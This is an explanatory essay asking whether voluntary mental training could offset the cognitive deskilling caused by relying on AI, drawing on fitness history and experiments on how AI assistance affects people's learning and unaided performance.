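# Could voluntary mental training offset cognitive disuse in a society that relies on AI?

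## What is the proposal, and what would have to be true for it to work?

Voluntary mental training is thinking that people choose to do, to keep or build an ability, when a machine could do it for them. Since 2024, several writers have suggested that it will become common as AI takes over more of the writing, coding and analysis that used to exercise people's minds. They compare this with what happened to physical labour. After machines took over most of the lifting, carrying and digging, some people began to run and lift weights in their free time. Perhaps people who no longer have to reason for a living will similarly do it for their health or for fun.

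The proposal matters beyond personal wellbeing because it bears on human oversight, in which people check what AI systems do and have the ability and authority to correct or stop them. Cognitive disuse, or doing less of a kind of thinking because a tool now does it, might erode that ability. If voluntary practice could offset the disuse, a society might hand most of its mental work to AI and still have people who can tell when the AI is wrong.

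### The comparison with exercise

In *Writes and Write-Nots*, the programmer and investor Paul Graham (2024) predicted that within a couple of decades few people will be able to write. Writing is hard, but prestigious jobs require it, so until recently almost anyone who could neither pay a ghostwriter nor plagiarise had to learn. AI removes that pressure. Graham therefore expects the passable writers to disappear, leaving good writers and people who cannot write at all. He thinks this would matter more than the loss of most blacksmiths, which seems to have caused no problem, because writing is a way of thinking and some thinking cannot happen without it. He adds that preindustrial work made most people strong, whereas the strong today are "only those who choose to be", and he expects the same to become true of the smart.

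Graham thinks some people will still choose to think. He does not say there will be enough of them, and he calls the resulting split between those who think and those who don't dangerous.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years and now builds courses, is more cheerful. In 2025 he talked to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, about what school would be for after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever work a person can. Education is useful before AGI, he said, and fun after it. People go to the gym even though machines do the heavy lifting, because exercise is enjoyable, healthy and makes them attractive, and he expects them to go to school for similar reasons. There is a condition. Most people give up on learning because the material is too hard or too easy for them, so somebody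 first has to build an AI tutor as good as an excellent human one. For historical support he points to aristocrats and the ancient Greeks, who had their needs met and cultivated their bodies and minds. (Aristocrats were, of course, a small and unusual slice of any population.)

Patel then asked whether this education would also help to keep humanity in control of AI. Karpathy replied that in the long term this is "a bit of a losing game". He allowed that people who understand a lot could stay in the loop for a transitional period, but after that, knowing things might become a sport, a kind of mental powerlifting. So even Karpathy, the most enthusiastic of these writers, does not offer the mental gym as a lasting safeguard.

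Others use the gym analogy to advise people on what to do now. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) compared a student who completes assignments with ChatGPT to someone who brings a forklift into the weight room and gets no stronger because the forklift lifts the weights. Chiang also argued that essay writing builds skills a graduate will need in any job, just as weightlifting helps an athlete in any sport. The forklift comparison does not support this broader claim about how far the benefits of practice spread.

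In *Keep the Robots Out of the Gym*, Daniel Miessler (2025) turned the gym analogy into a rule for sorting tasks. A machine may as well do the lifting on a manual job, where the aim is to move the object, but not in a gym, where the lifting itself is the aim. He counts critical thinking, problem solving and building arguments among his own gym tasks. He admits that he will still give many of them to AI because his work consists of them, so he has set up a weekly session in which his AI assistant quizzes him on how it did the work and why. Explaining the AI's work may not exercise these skills as much as doing the work himself would.

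In *Should You Use AI for a Task?*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier applied the rule to his public policy students in July 2026. A task is work, and can be left to AI, if someone needs it done, nobody cares how, and the AI is reliable enough. A student's policy memo is gym, because the world doesn't need more policy memos. As Schneier puts it, "No one pays us to go to the gym." He adds that his years of writing let him spot polished prose that makes no sense, which his students cannot yet do. He tells every class this, but they still use AI, partly because they fear looking bad next to classmates who do.

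In a comment on Schneier's essay, a reader using the name Lambda objected that hardly any task is purely work or purely gym. People mostly improve as a side effect of trying to get something done. For example, a programmer who tracks down a bug without help learns the code along the way. The objection seems right, and it is a problem for the rule, because a person who sorts her tasks carefully and gives all the work tasks to AI also gives up much of the exercise.

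Two preprints, papers released before peer review, propose institutions for this training. *Cognitive Gym* proposes structured settings for training attention, reflection, emotional intelligence and moral reasoning, modelled on the gyms that arose in response to sedentary industrial life. It is a conceptual design for others to develop. *The Cognitive Obesity Hypothesis* (2026) recommends a "cognitive physical education" of regular, timetabled practice in reasoning, memory and writing without AI, along with clubs, leagues and personal scores. It also identifies a serious weakness in the comparison with physical exercise. Unlike a weak arm, weakened reasoning may make people worse at judging the AI that replaced it, so they may not notice that they need to train.

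Fitness advice usually covers diet as well as exercise, and in *In Defense of Thinking* the computer scientist Cal Newport proposes something like a mental diet. He wants people to give up social media, which he likens to junk food, leave their phones on the charger at home, and use AI at work only where it makes them smarter.

### The basic concepts

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to something outside one's head, such as a notebook, a calculator or an AI model. A diner who splits the bill on her phone is offloading. Offloading can be harmless. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) gives the example of adults with calculators, who already know arithmetic and gain speed while losing little or nothing. Finding out whether the diner has lost anything requires testing her unaided performance, which is how well she does the task without the tool.

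If she can't divide a bill without her phone, she may have lost the skill because she no longer practised it. This is deskilling, which Chalkidis and Søgaard describe as gradual and partial. Or the phone may have done her sums since childhood, so that she never learned to divide, which is failure to acquire a skill. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) has a separate mathematical term for each: a learning rate that is much lower when AI helps with the task, and an atrophy rate that reduces existing skill. The difference matters for the gym idea because maintenance practice can only preserve a skill that someone already has. Chiang and Schneier are mostly worried about students, who may not have acquired the skills yet.

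David Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, puts practice and disuse into one equation. Let *c* be a user's competence, scored by what she can do with the tool withdrawn, and let *x* be the share of the steps in a task that she hands to the tool. In slightly simplified notation:

rate of change of *c* = *r*(1 − *x*)(*m* − *c*) − *μxc*

The first part is growth from the steps she does herself, which occurs at a learning rate *r* and slows as her competence approaches a ceiling *m*. The second part is loss from the steps she hands over, at a rate *μ*. The ceiling depends on the tool, and is high for a map, whose workings a user can rebuild in her head, and low for satellite navigation, which hides them. If learning and loss run at the same rate and the share of steps she hands over, *x*, stays fixed, her competence settles at *m*(1 − *x*), so someone who hands over nine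 steps in ten ends up at a tenth of the ceiling.

But *x* does not stay fixed. In Krakauer's model, people hand over more once their competence slips, which lowers it further, so the outcome depends heavily on how competent they were to begin with. On a scale of tool availability from 0 to 1, a user who never learned the task collapses into dependence at about 0.38, while a well-trained user does so only at about 0.87. These figures are outputs of a model with chosen settings, not measurements of people. The equation also has only one *c*, so it assumes that whatever the user practises is the skill she needs.

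People have many abilities, and it is not obvious how they are related. Filling in a familiar tax return takes a specific skill, while working out a strange form in a foreign country draws on a more general ability. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) use the standard psychological terms. Fluid intelligence is reasoning in new situations with little help from acquired knowledge, and crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skill that come from learning and experience. They allow for AI to improve or weaken either one, and treat irreversible decline as an open empirical question.

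The gym comparison depends heavily on mental training building a general ability. *The Cognitive Obesity Hypothesis* likens fluid capacity to muscle. Muscle is useful because strength built in one exercise carries over to other tasks, so bench pressing also helps with lifting a suitcase. If thinking is more like a collection of languages, the proposal is less likely to work, because practising one skill would do very little for the others, just as practising French does little for one's Polish.

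Psychologists call this spread of benefits "transfer". Someone who does a sudoku every morning will probably get faster at sudoku. If she also gets better at a similar number puzzle, that is near transfer, because the new task is much like the one she trained on. If she gets better at finding the flaw in a mortgage offer, a task unlike sudoku, that is far transfer. Chiang's claim about essays assumes far transfer, as does Karpathy's remark, later in the Patel interview, that physics is the best school subject for "booting up a brain". Brain training consists of repeated exercises, usually on a computer, that aim to strengthen a general capacity such as memory or attention, so it also assumes at least some transfer.

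Researchers often report the size of an improvement as an effect size (*d*), the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores spread. Suppose scores on a pub quiz have a standard deviation of 10 points, and half the regulars train for a month. If they then average 2 points more than the others, *d* is 0.2, which is small. If they average 8 points more, *d* is 0.8, which is large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained player would beat about 58% of the untrained players in the first case and about 79% in the second.

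Overseeing a machine requires the ability to judge its output and the authority to reject it. A pharmacist who can check a computer's suggested dose and refuse to dispense it has both, unlike a customer who reads the label. Even the pharmacist is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice or to miss what it fails to flag. AI researchers have paid little attention to how deskilling might affect such checks. When Chalkidis and Søgaard searched titles and abstracts from leading AI conferences, they found that ten of 18,000 papers in 2025 were about threats to cognition and mental health, and none were about deskilling.

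### Five claims

Much of the case for mental gyms concerns the good of the person who trains. If Karpathy's future students enjoy learning and it does them good, he was right, whatever happens to the AI systems around them. A safeguard has to meet a harder standard. For voluntary training to protect oversight, all of the following must be true:

1. Disuse erodes skills.
2. Practice preserves them.
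3. The practice reaches the skills that oversight needs.
4. Enough of the right people do it.
5. The preserved skill is good enough to catch AI errors.

Requiring all five claims to be true is demanding. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all five hold would be about 33%. If the claim about disuse were false, however, that would be good news, because people who had already learned a skill would keep it without training. Those who never learned it would still need teaching.

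The best evidence on disuse comes from testing the same people before and after a stretch without practice, or from giving AI to a randomly chosen group for a while and then taking it away. Surveys that compare heavy and light users of AI are weaker evidence because, as *The Cognitive Obesity Hypothesis* acknowledges, people who reason poorly may just be more eager to use AI.

Retention experiments can test whether practice preserves skills. Some people get refresher sessions after their initial training, others do not, and everyone takes the same test months later. Researchers can also vary the sessions to learn how much practice is enough, which matters if busy people are to do it voluntarily. The kind of practice matters too. Deliberate practice targets a specific part of performance with feedback and full effort, unlike a casual activity such as doing a crossword on the train.

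It is harder to show that the practice improves the right skills. Someone has to study overseers at work to establish what they do. Transfer experiments then have to show that training improves those skills as well as scores on the training exercises. Preferably, a comparison group would do an equally engaging activity, to rule out enthusiasm as the explanation for any gain. Studies of experts working outside their own field and trials of teaching people to reason are both relevant. Research on cognitive reserve, the proposed ability of some brains to keep working well despite ageing or disease, is less directly relevant. Researchers link reserve to education and mental activity, but resilience to disease in old age differs from a healthy adult's skill at checking an argument.

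For voluntary training to work, enough people would have to take part. The nearest precedent is exercise, and surveys show who does it now that most jobs no longer require it. Enrolment and drop-out figures from voluntary courses offer another guide. But even high participation would gain society little if it left out the people who check AI's work, such as the radiologist who signs off an AI's reading of a scan.

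The remaining question is whether skilled reviewers can catch the AI's errors. The useful experiments plant mistakes in AI output and count how many are found by reviewers of differing skill under near-normal working conditions. Schneier is confident that he can spot hollow prose, but his claim concerns student memos and the AI of mid-2026. A detection rate applies only to a particular system and task. A reviewer could keep all her skill for ten years and still catch a smaller share of errors if the AI's mistakes became subtler faster than she improved.

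## What happened to fitness when exercise became a choice?

Graham and Karpathy both treat physical exercise as the precedent for voluntary thinking, and researchers have tracked exercise for more than half a century. Far more Americans say they exercise by choice now than in 1960. But this exercise has replaced only part of the exertion that machines took over, and average fitness seems to have fallen in many richer countries.

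### The exertion that machines took over

Church, Thomas and colleagues estimated how much less energy Americans used at work in 2008 than in 1960 (*Trends over 5 Decades in U.S. Occupation-Related Physical Activity*, 2011). They took government counts of the workers in each industry over that period and gave each industry a typical intensity in metabolic equivalents (METs), where one MET is the rate at which a body burns energy at rest. Construction rates 4 METs and finance 1.5. They then averaged across the workforce, assuming an eight-hour day and the body weights of the early 1960s. Jobs that demand at least moderate effort fell from 48% of the total to 20%, and daily energy use at work fell by about 140 calories for men and 124 for women.

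A hundred and forty calories is roughly the amount in a can of cola. Church and colleagues concluded that 150 minutes of moderate exercise a week, the minimum in the federal guidelines, would have made up the loss. The real loss was probably larger, because their method only captures changes caused by workers moving between industries. They rated factory work at 3 METs for the whole period, although machines made it much lighter.

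Housework became lighter too. Fewer than 1% of American homes had a microwave oven in 1970, and more than 90% did by 2005. *45-Year Trends in Women's Use of Time and Household Management Energy Expenditure* (Archer, Shook and colleagues, 2013) used diaries in which people account for a whole day. Women aged 19 to 64 spent 25.7 hours a week on cooking, washing up, laundry and cleaning in 1965, and 13.3 hours in 2010. As a result, they burned 1,857 fewer calories a week.

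Women spent little of those twelve hours on exercise, which gives some reason to doubt that people will train their minds once AI frees up their day. Their exercise rose by a little over an hour a week and their screen time by about eight. The extra exercise burned 460 calories a week, a quarter of what they had lost. Even that is an overestimate, because Archer and colleagues rated all exercise at 4.5 METs although most of it was walking. However, many women had moved into paid jobs, and the calculations leave out any exertion at work.

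In *Time use and physical activity*, Ng and Popkin (2012) tried to estimate adults' total physical activity. They multiplied the hours adults spent on each activity by its intensity, then added the results to get a total in MET-hours.

| MET-hours a week, US adults | 1965 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 151.7 | 89.0 |
| Housework | 55.6 | 40.9 |
| Travel | 21.7 | 17.8 |
| Active leisure | 6.3 | 11.9 |

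Active leisure nearly doubled, but the gain offset only about 7% of the decline in the other three categories of physical activity. In Britain between 1961 and 2005, it offset 10% of the decline in activity at work and at home.

The 7% figure is probably too low. Ng and Popkin count an hour at a desk as activity and an hour in front of the television as none, so someone who works less and watches more appears to lose exertion despite sitting for both. Church and colleagues found a much smaller loss at work, equivalent to about 9 MET-hours a week, and the same gain in leisure exercise would cover around 60% of that. But their estimate leaves out housework, travel and the machines that made factory jobs easier. The share that exercise replaced is therefore quite uncertain, but it is less than the full loss in both estimates.

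### The fitness boom

When the fitness promoter Jack LaLanne opened a gym in Oakland in the 1930s, he had to hire a blacksmith to make the equipment, according to *How Fitness Joined the Middle-Class Mainstream*, a History News Network review of Natalia Mehlman Petrzela's book *Fit Nation*. At the time, a lean or muscular body suggested manual labour, and many people saw fat as a sign of wealth. By the mid-1980s, the middle classes felt they ought to work out.

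In 1961, 24% of American adults told Gallup that they exercised daily, and in 1977, 47% did. These figures appear in Sports Illustrated's *Hold On There, America*, a sceptical report on the boom from 1983. Petrzela gives 59% for 1984. (She also gives 50% for 1968, which is hard to believe, since AARP's *The Rise and Fall of the Fitness Generation* puts that year below 24%.)

Many people overstated how much they exercised. In 1978 the pollster Louis Harris found that 59% of adults claimed to exercise regularly but only 15% were active enough to become fit. In another poll, some of the people who said they exercised "strongly each day" were counting their jobs, many of which were not strenuous. Brooks (1988), in *Adult Physical Activity Behavior*, analysed a market research survey from 1984, the year of Petrzela's 59%, and found that fewer than 20% of adults aged 25 to 64 were active often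 enough to benefit their hearts. That survey left out walking for exercise, but Brooks also analysed time diaries from 1981 that included it, and the figure was still only 10% to 16%. Researchers who ask people how often they think without AI should expect similar exaggeration.

In the diaries that Archer and colleagues used, the energy women spent on exercise did rise, more than doubling between the 1960s and the 1980s. It then stopped growing, and by 2010 it was slightly below its peak. Particular activities declined faster. Jogging peaked in 1984, when 18% of Americans told Gallup that they jogged, and fell to about 13% by 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times.

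### Why people took it up

Heart disease gave people a reason to exercise. In *The Fitness Movement and the Fitness Center Industry, 1960-2000*, the historian Marc Stern (2008) traces the movement partly to growing alarm about heart and lung health in a nation that no longer did much physical work. Kenneth Cooper, a doctor, supplied a method in his 1968 bestseller *Aerobics*. But health was not the only motive, and perhaps not the main one. Stern quotes the doctor Warren Guild, who said in 1971 that people don't do things merely because they are good for them, and that wanting to look trim was entirely normal.

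Exercise also became a mark of status. Companies opened gyms for their staff, often only for more valuable employees, because they expected fit executives to be more productive and miss less work. One study that Stern cites found that 91% of executives exercised regularly by 1987. As machines took over manual labor, people came to associate a trim body with discipline and spare time rather than physical work.

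People also had more places to exercise. The number of private fitness clubs in the US grew from 3,000 in 1978 to almost 20,000 in 2002, and membership grew from 1.7 million in 1972 to 42.7 million in 2006. The clubs offered machines and shelter from the weather, and the company of other members made a boring and sometimes painful activity easier to bear. The clubs also had mirrors, and Stern suspects that the chance of being watched made members work harder, though he offers this only as a hypothesis.

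Government campaigns came earlier and concentrated on children. President Eisenhower founded a council on youth fitness in 1956, after American schoolchildren did much worse on fitness tests than children in Austria, Switzerland and Italy. Schools added running and strength training, and national test scores rose significantly between 1957–58 and 1964–65. The campaign then lost momentum, and scores barely changed over the next decade. Sports Illustrated pointed out that the adult fitness boom that followed coincided with cuts to gym classes and public recreation. When California let older high school students drop physical education, barely half of those at Irvine High signed up for it.

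These causes overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Most of those that got adults to exercise involved the hope of a personal benefit, such as a longer life, a better body or higher-status acquaintances.

### Who exercises now, and how fit people are

In 2024, 47.2% of American adults met the aerobic guideline in their leisure time, according to *Aerobic Physical Activity Among Adults Age 18 and Older* (2026), from the US National Center for Health Statistics. The guidelines also call for muscle-strengthening exercise on at least two days a week, and far fewer people do both. Haile and Zablotsky (2024), in *QuickStats*, put the share at 22.5% of adults aged 25 and over in 2022, ranging from 12.2% of those with a high school education or less to 33.6% of those with a degree.

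Both figures come from what people told interviewers. Church and colleagues noted that in older surveys one in four Americans said they met the recommendation, but when researchers fitted people with motion sensors, only one in twenty did.

Lack of time doesn't seem to explain why people don't exercise. *Free Time and Physical Activity Among Americans 15 Years or Older* (Sturm and Cohen, 2019) found that every social group examined averaged at least four and a half hours of free time a day, and that free time had no direct relationship with physical activity. Publishing advice doesn't seem to have helped much. The government issued new guidelines in 2008, and Time reported that the share of people meeting the aerobic target in one survey went from 63% in 2007–08 to 65% in 2015–16, while average sitting time rose from 5.7 to 6.4 hours a day. (That survey gives higher figures than the NCHS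 one, so only its trend matters here.) Even small fees can put people off. When Seattle began charging a dollar per person for its city sports leagues, participation fell by more than half in some basketball leagues.

Physical activity is declining worldwide. *National, regional, and global trends in insufficient physical activity among adults*, which pools 507 surveys, reports that 23.4% of adults did less than the recommended amount in 2000, 26.4% in 2010 and 31.3% in 2022.

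Researchers in Tromsø, a municipality in northern Norway, have asked the same population about physical activity at work and in leisure for decades. *Secular trends and correlates of physical activity* (Morseth, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2016) covers 1979 to 2008, and *Time trends in physical activity in the Tromsø study* (Morseth and Hopstock, 2020) continues to 2016. The share of people whose work was mostly sedentary rose at every survey, from about 35% to 57%. The surveys counted people as exercising in their leisure time if they did at least four hours a week of sport or heavy gardening, or trained hard regularly. That share fell from 23% to 16% by 2001, then rose to 28%. So for about two decades, people became less active both at work and in their leisure time. Over the whole period, the share who exercised rose by five percentage points, compared with 22 for sedentary work.

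In 2007–08, people in heavy manual jobs had about 56% higher odds of being in a more active leisure group than people in sedentary jobs, after adjustment for education, age, health and other differences. If people exercised to make up for sitting at work, we would expect the opposite. More educated people also exercised more, which suggests that office workers who exercise may do so because of their background and not because they sit all day. This pattern doesn't hold in every population. According to *Revisiting the physical activity paradox*, people with physically heavy jobs often do less vigorous exercise in their free time, perhaps because they are tired.

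Habits also lasted. Tromsø residents who trained hard in 1979–80 were far more likely than inactive ones to be exercising 28 years later.

The best evidence on fitness itself comes from tests. *Decline in cardiorespiratory fitness in the Swedish working force* (Ekblom-Bak, Ekblom and colleagues, 2018) used exercise-bike tests from health checks to estimate the maximal oxygen uptake of 354,277 workers. This is a standard measure of how well the heart, lungs and muscles supply and use oxygen, and it fell by 6.7% on average between 1995 and 2017. Yet people in northern Sweden reported more physical activity over much of this period, in a study that Morseth and Hopstock cite. According to *Revisiting the physical activity paradox*, the decline was steeper among people in manual and low-skilled jobs, and a review of more than 2.5 million adults in richer countries confirmed the downward trend.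 *Longitudinal Change and Tracking of Health-Related Physical Fitness in Adolescents* cites an estimate that young people's fitness also fell, by about 10% between 1975 and 2000.

Meanwhile, the best athletes improved, at least in timed events. The marathon record fell from 2:15:16, set by Abebe Bikila in 1960, to 2:00:35, set by Kelvin Kiptum in 2023. The comparison with Swedish workers is loose, since both runners came from East Africa and Kiptum had much better shoes. Still, marathon records are poor evidence of how fit ordinary adults are. If Graham is right about a split between those who think and those who don't, a few brilliant unaided thinkers would be equally poor evidence that most people could still check an argument.

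### How far the comparison holds

Physical fitness is fairly general. Someone who takes up running will also find it easier to climb stairs or cycle to work. But most exercise physiologists whom Sports Illustrated consulted rejected the claim that strength machines also train the heart, and the head of physical education at the West Point military academy blamed a rise in shoulder injuries on cadets who ran a lot and neglected their upper bodies. This is why there are separate guidelines for aerobic and strength exercise. People can manage two kinds of training, but mental training would require far more if every field in which people use AI needed its own practice, so that checking a legal argument didn't prepare someone to check a drug trial. Whether it would depends on how well mental practice transfers between fields.

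Health officials also recommend a specific amount of exercise, 150 to 300 minutes of moderate aerobic activity a week or 75 to 150 minutes of vigorous activity, and a test on a bike can show whether it is working. No comparable prescription exists for reasoning. *The Cognitive Obesity Hypothesis* recommends regular practice but doesn't specify what kind, how much or how difficult it should be. But most people who joined the fitness boom didn't know how much exercise they needed either. According to *Status of the 1990 physical fitness and exercise objectives* (1987), only 5.1% of Americans surveyed in 1985 knew how long, how often and how hard they had to exercise to strengthen their hearts and lungs. People can start without a prescription, but they can't tell whether they are doing enough.

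Exercise also offers some encouragement, because the work machines replaced was often poor training. Much physical activity at work is too gentle to improve heart fitness, however tiring it is over a whole day. Morseth and Hopstock cite a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones) in which men with very active jobs had an 18% higher risk of death than men with inactive jobs, though the two groups may have differed in other ways too. A few short runs a week may do more for the heart than forty hours on a factory floor. Paid mental work could be similar. An accountant who spends her days copying figures between spreadsheets gets little practice in reasoning, and an hour of hard problems might more than replace it. If this conjecture is right, voluntary training would not have to take as many hours as the work AI replaces.

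The rewards of physical and mental training are less alike. Someone who exercises gets most of the benefit herself, and other people can see it. Someone who keeps her reasoning sharp is harder to cheat and may enjoy the practice, but when she uses that skill to check an AI's work, much of the benefit goes to strangers. If an engineer spots a flaw in an AI's design for a bridge, thousands of drivers are safer, but few of them will know what she did. She therefore has less incentive to train for that than to get fit.

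AI also makes mental fitness easier to fake than physical fitness, because anyone can hand in a fluent memo that a chatbot wrote. Supervised contests would show who can do the work themselves, and *The Cognitive Obesity Hypothesis* proposes leagues. But leagues might discourage less talented people, as school sport has. Sports Illustrated reported that in gym classes built around competitive sport, the talented few flourished, while many of the others gave up physical activity altogether by the age of 13 or 14.

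According to *The Cognitive Obesity Hypothesis*, people may not notice that their reasoning has weakened, whereas an unfit person gets out of breath on the stairs. The exercise surveys make this more worrying, because people greatly overestimated how active they were despite constant feedback from their bodies.

The comparison with physical fitness is weakest on what society needs from the people who train. When most adults are unfit, much of the burden falls on them and their doctors, but machines still do the heavy lifting. A forklift driver can see that a pallet is about to fall without being strong enough to lift it. A person who checks an AI's argument, however, needs at least some of the ability that produced it. She may not need all of it, because checking is often easier than producing. For example, a child can confirm that a finished sudoku is correct without being able to solve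 it. But if her ability falls below the level that checking requires, she will approve flawed work, such as an unsafe design for a bridge.

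## Does relying on AI weaken people's own skills?

Several studies have found that people who get their answers from AI tend to do somewhat worse when they have to work without it, and that students who have it do their homework usually learn less. Researchers have much less evidence that AI weakens a skill someone already has. Most of that evidence comes from 19 doctors in Poland, and a later trial in Norway found no such loss.

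Poor performance after using AI doesn't always mean that someone has lost a skill or failed to learn one. A translator who botches a contract without her usual AI may just have lost patience with slow work, in which case a night's rest or a bonus might improve her work.

### Less effort once the AI is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the US. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their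 score. The second experiment repeated the first with more people and a better design. The third used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college entrance test.

Each time, people who had just had AI solved fewer of the last three problems than the control group, who never had it.

| Last three problems | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control | *d* for solving |
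|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | 0.45 |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | 0.20 |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | 0.42 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. Together with a simple attention check, this rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the control group lost its weakest members while the AI group kept them. The researchers point this out. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with three easy problems before anyone had AI, and removed about 12% of each group. The effect shrank by more than half, and the difference in skipping became small enough to be due to chance.

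In all three experiments, about half of the shortfall came from extra skipped problems and half from extra wrong answers, so people did more than give up sooner. But the wrong answers don't show that they had lost any ability, because practice and carelessness could also explain them. The control group had just done a run of problems unaided, which is good practice for the next three, and people on flat pay who have got used to instant answers may well be careless.

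How people used the AI seemed to matter a lot. After the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% said they had asked for hints or clarifications, and 12% said they hadn't used it. Those who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who said they asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group.

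People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the results don't show that hints are harmless. Those who ignored it solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% in the control group, although neither group had any help from it. Since ignoring the AI can't have improved their skill with fractions, they were probably more able or more motivated from the start, even though the three easy screening problems didn't reveal it. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints.

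Liu and colleagues tested everyone within about 15 minutes, so they don't know whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. They suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so ordinary effort starts to feel slow. If so, some of the effect might wear off after a few slow tasks.

Paying people for correct answers may also help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that did this with 124 graduates, who solved puzzles by using clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in one of three randomly assigned conditions, then alone again. During the 20 minutes, one group had no AI. The other two could ask an AI to reveal an object's position, which deducted 0.1 or 0.18 points from the one point they earned for solving a puzzle.

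In the final part of the session, all three groups placed objects equally accurately, but the group with cheaper help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that never had AI. Everyone had improved over the session, though people with cheaper help seemed to improve least. The evidence for that difference is weak, since it passes only a lenient statistical test. Wu and colleagues also found that people who asked for help did worse afterwards than those who didn't, but here too the participants had chosen for themselves whether to ask.

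### Failing to learn

Software engineers often learn new libraries (packages of ready-made code) on the job. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 engineers two tasks using a library none had tried before. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers did the work, although the gap of 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference was large (*d* = 0.74), and the AI group didn't finish the tasks significantly faster.

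The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check what an AI has written. Shen and Tamkin think the engineers without AI learned more about errors because they made more of them and had to fix them.

The researchers watched the screen recordings and found that about half of the AI users had learned a good deal. Four engineers who let the assistant write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four, who kept asking it to fix or check their code, averaged 24% and were the slowest. But seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, about the same as the engineers without AI. Two others had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86%. Two people is a small sample, though, and they may have been engineers who learn well anyway. Miessler's weekly session, in which his assistant quizzes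 him on its work, follows a similar idea.

Shen and Tamkin had trouble stopping some participants from using AI. In their first pilot, 35% of those who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. In the second, they gave a stricter warning, but about 25% still did. They then switched to another recruitment platform and recorded participants' screens.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a larger experiment with about 1,000 Turkish high school students. Students practised maths in 90-minute sessions and then took a closed-book test. Those with a GPT-4 tool that gave direct answers did better during practice but 17% worse on the test, according to *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026).

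A third group used a version with guardrails meant to make them learn. Reviewers disagree somewhat about how well this worked. According to *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, the guardrails largely prevented the harm, while Liu and colleagues write that they partially prevented it. In both accounts, the same underlying model did less damage when it withheld the answers. Strömberg and colleagues also cite a Harvard experiment in which first-year physics students learned more, in less time, from a specially designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class.

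Even an ordinary assistant can help people learn. Contractor and Reyes, in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), found that students who could use AI in a learning session later scored about 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without it. A smaller gain remained a week later. Some of the AI users broke the rules on the first test, but excluding them, under various definitions of rule-breaking, gives estimates from 0.15 to 0.27, so cheating doesn't seem to explain the result. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, the gains went mostly to students who had the assistant explain concepts. Students who had it write text for them lost their advantage when they could no longer use it.

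Other experiments found no clear effect on learning in either direction. The same review describes one by Fan and colleagues, in which 117 people wrote essays. ChatGPT improved the essays but made no detectable difference to what the writers learned. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) covers a course on mathematical proofs, in which 75 randomly chosen students got access to AI earlier than 78 others. Early access raised their homework scores by about 2.6 points but did not detectably improve their scores on the next exam.

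One widely discussed experiment provides little evidence on this question. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or unaided. Those using a chatbot had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and 83% of them couldn't accurately quote the essay they had just written. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, call this "suggestive at most", partly because Kohrs and colleagues have since documented problems with the study's analysis and reporting. In any case, we would expect less brain activity when a tool does part of a task, and that activity doesn't show how well the person would write later.

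### Thirty months of homework

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two. Strömberg and colleagues used school records covering up to 30 months for 26,811 pupils in one county in central China. Over that period, the share of pupils using generative AI rose from almost none to about 80%. The researchers compared the change in pupils' marks after they started using AI with the change over the same months among pupils who never used it.

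Among pupils who used AI, homework marks rose by 18% and the average time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45. But their marks on the monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within about six months. Scores fell more slowly on the entrance exams for high school and college, which cover several years of material. Pupils who had been using AI for at least two years scored 24% lower on the high school exam and 18% lower on the college one. Across all users, many of whom had started recently, the drop was about 7%.

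Most of the pupils appear to have let AI do their homework. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished their assignments in under 50 minutes, which almost no one managed without it. Pupils who used AI but spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam marks. Losses also rose with use, from about 5% among pupils who reported using AI for at most an hour a week to 30% among those who reported five hours or more.

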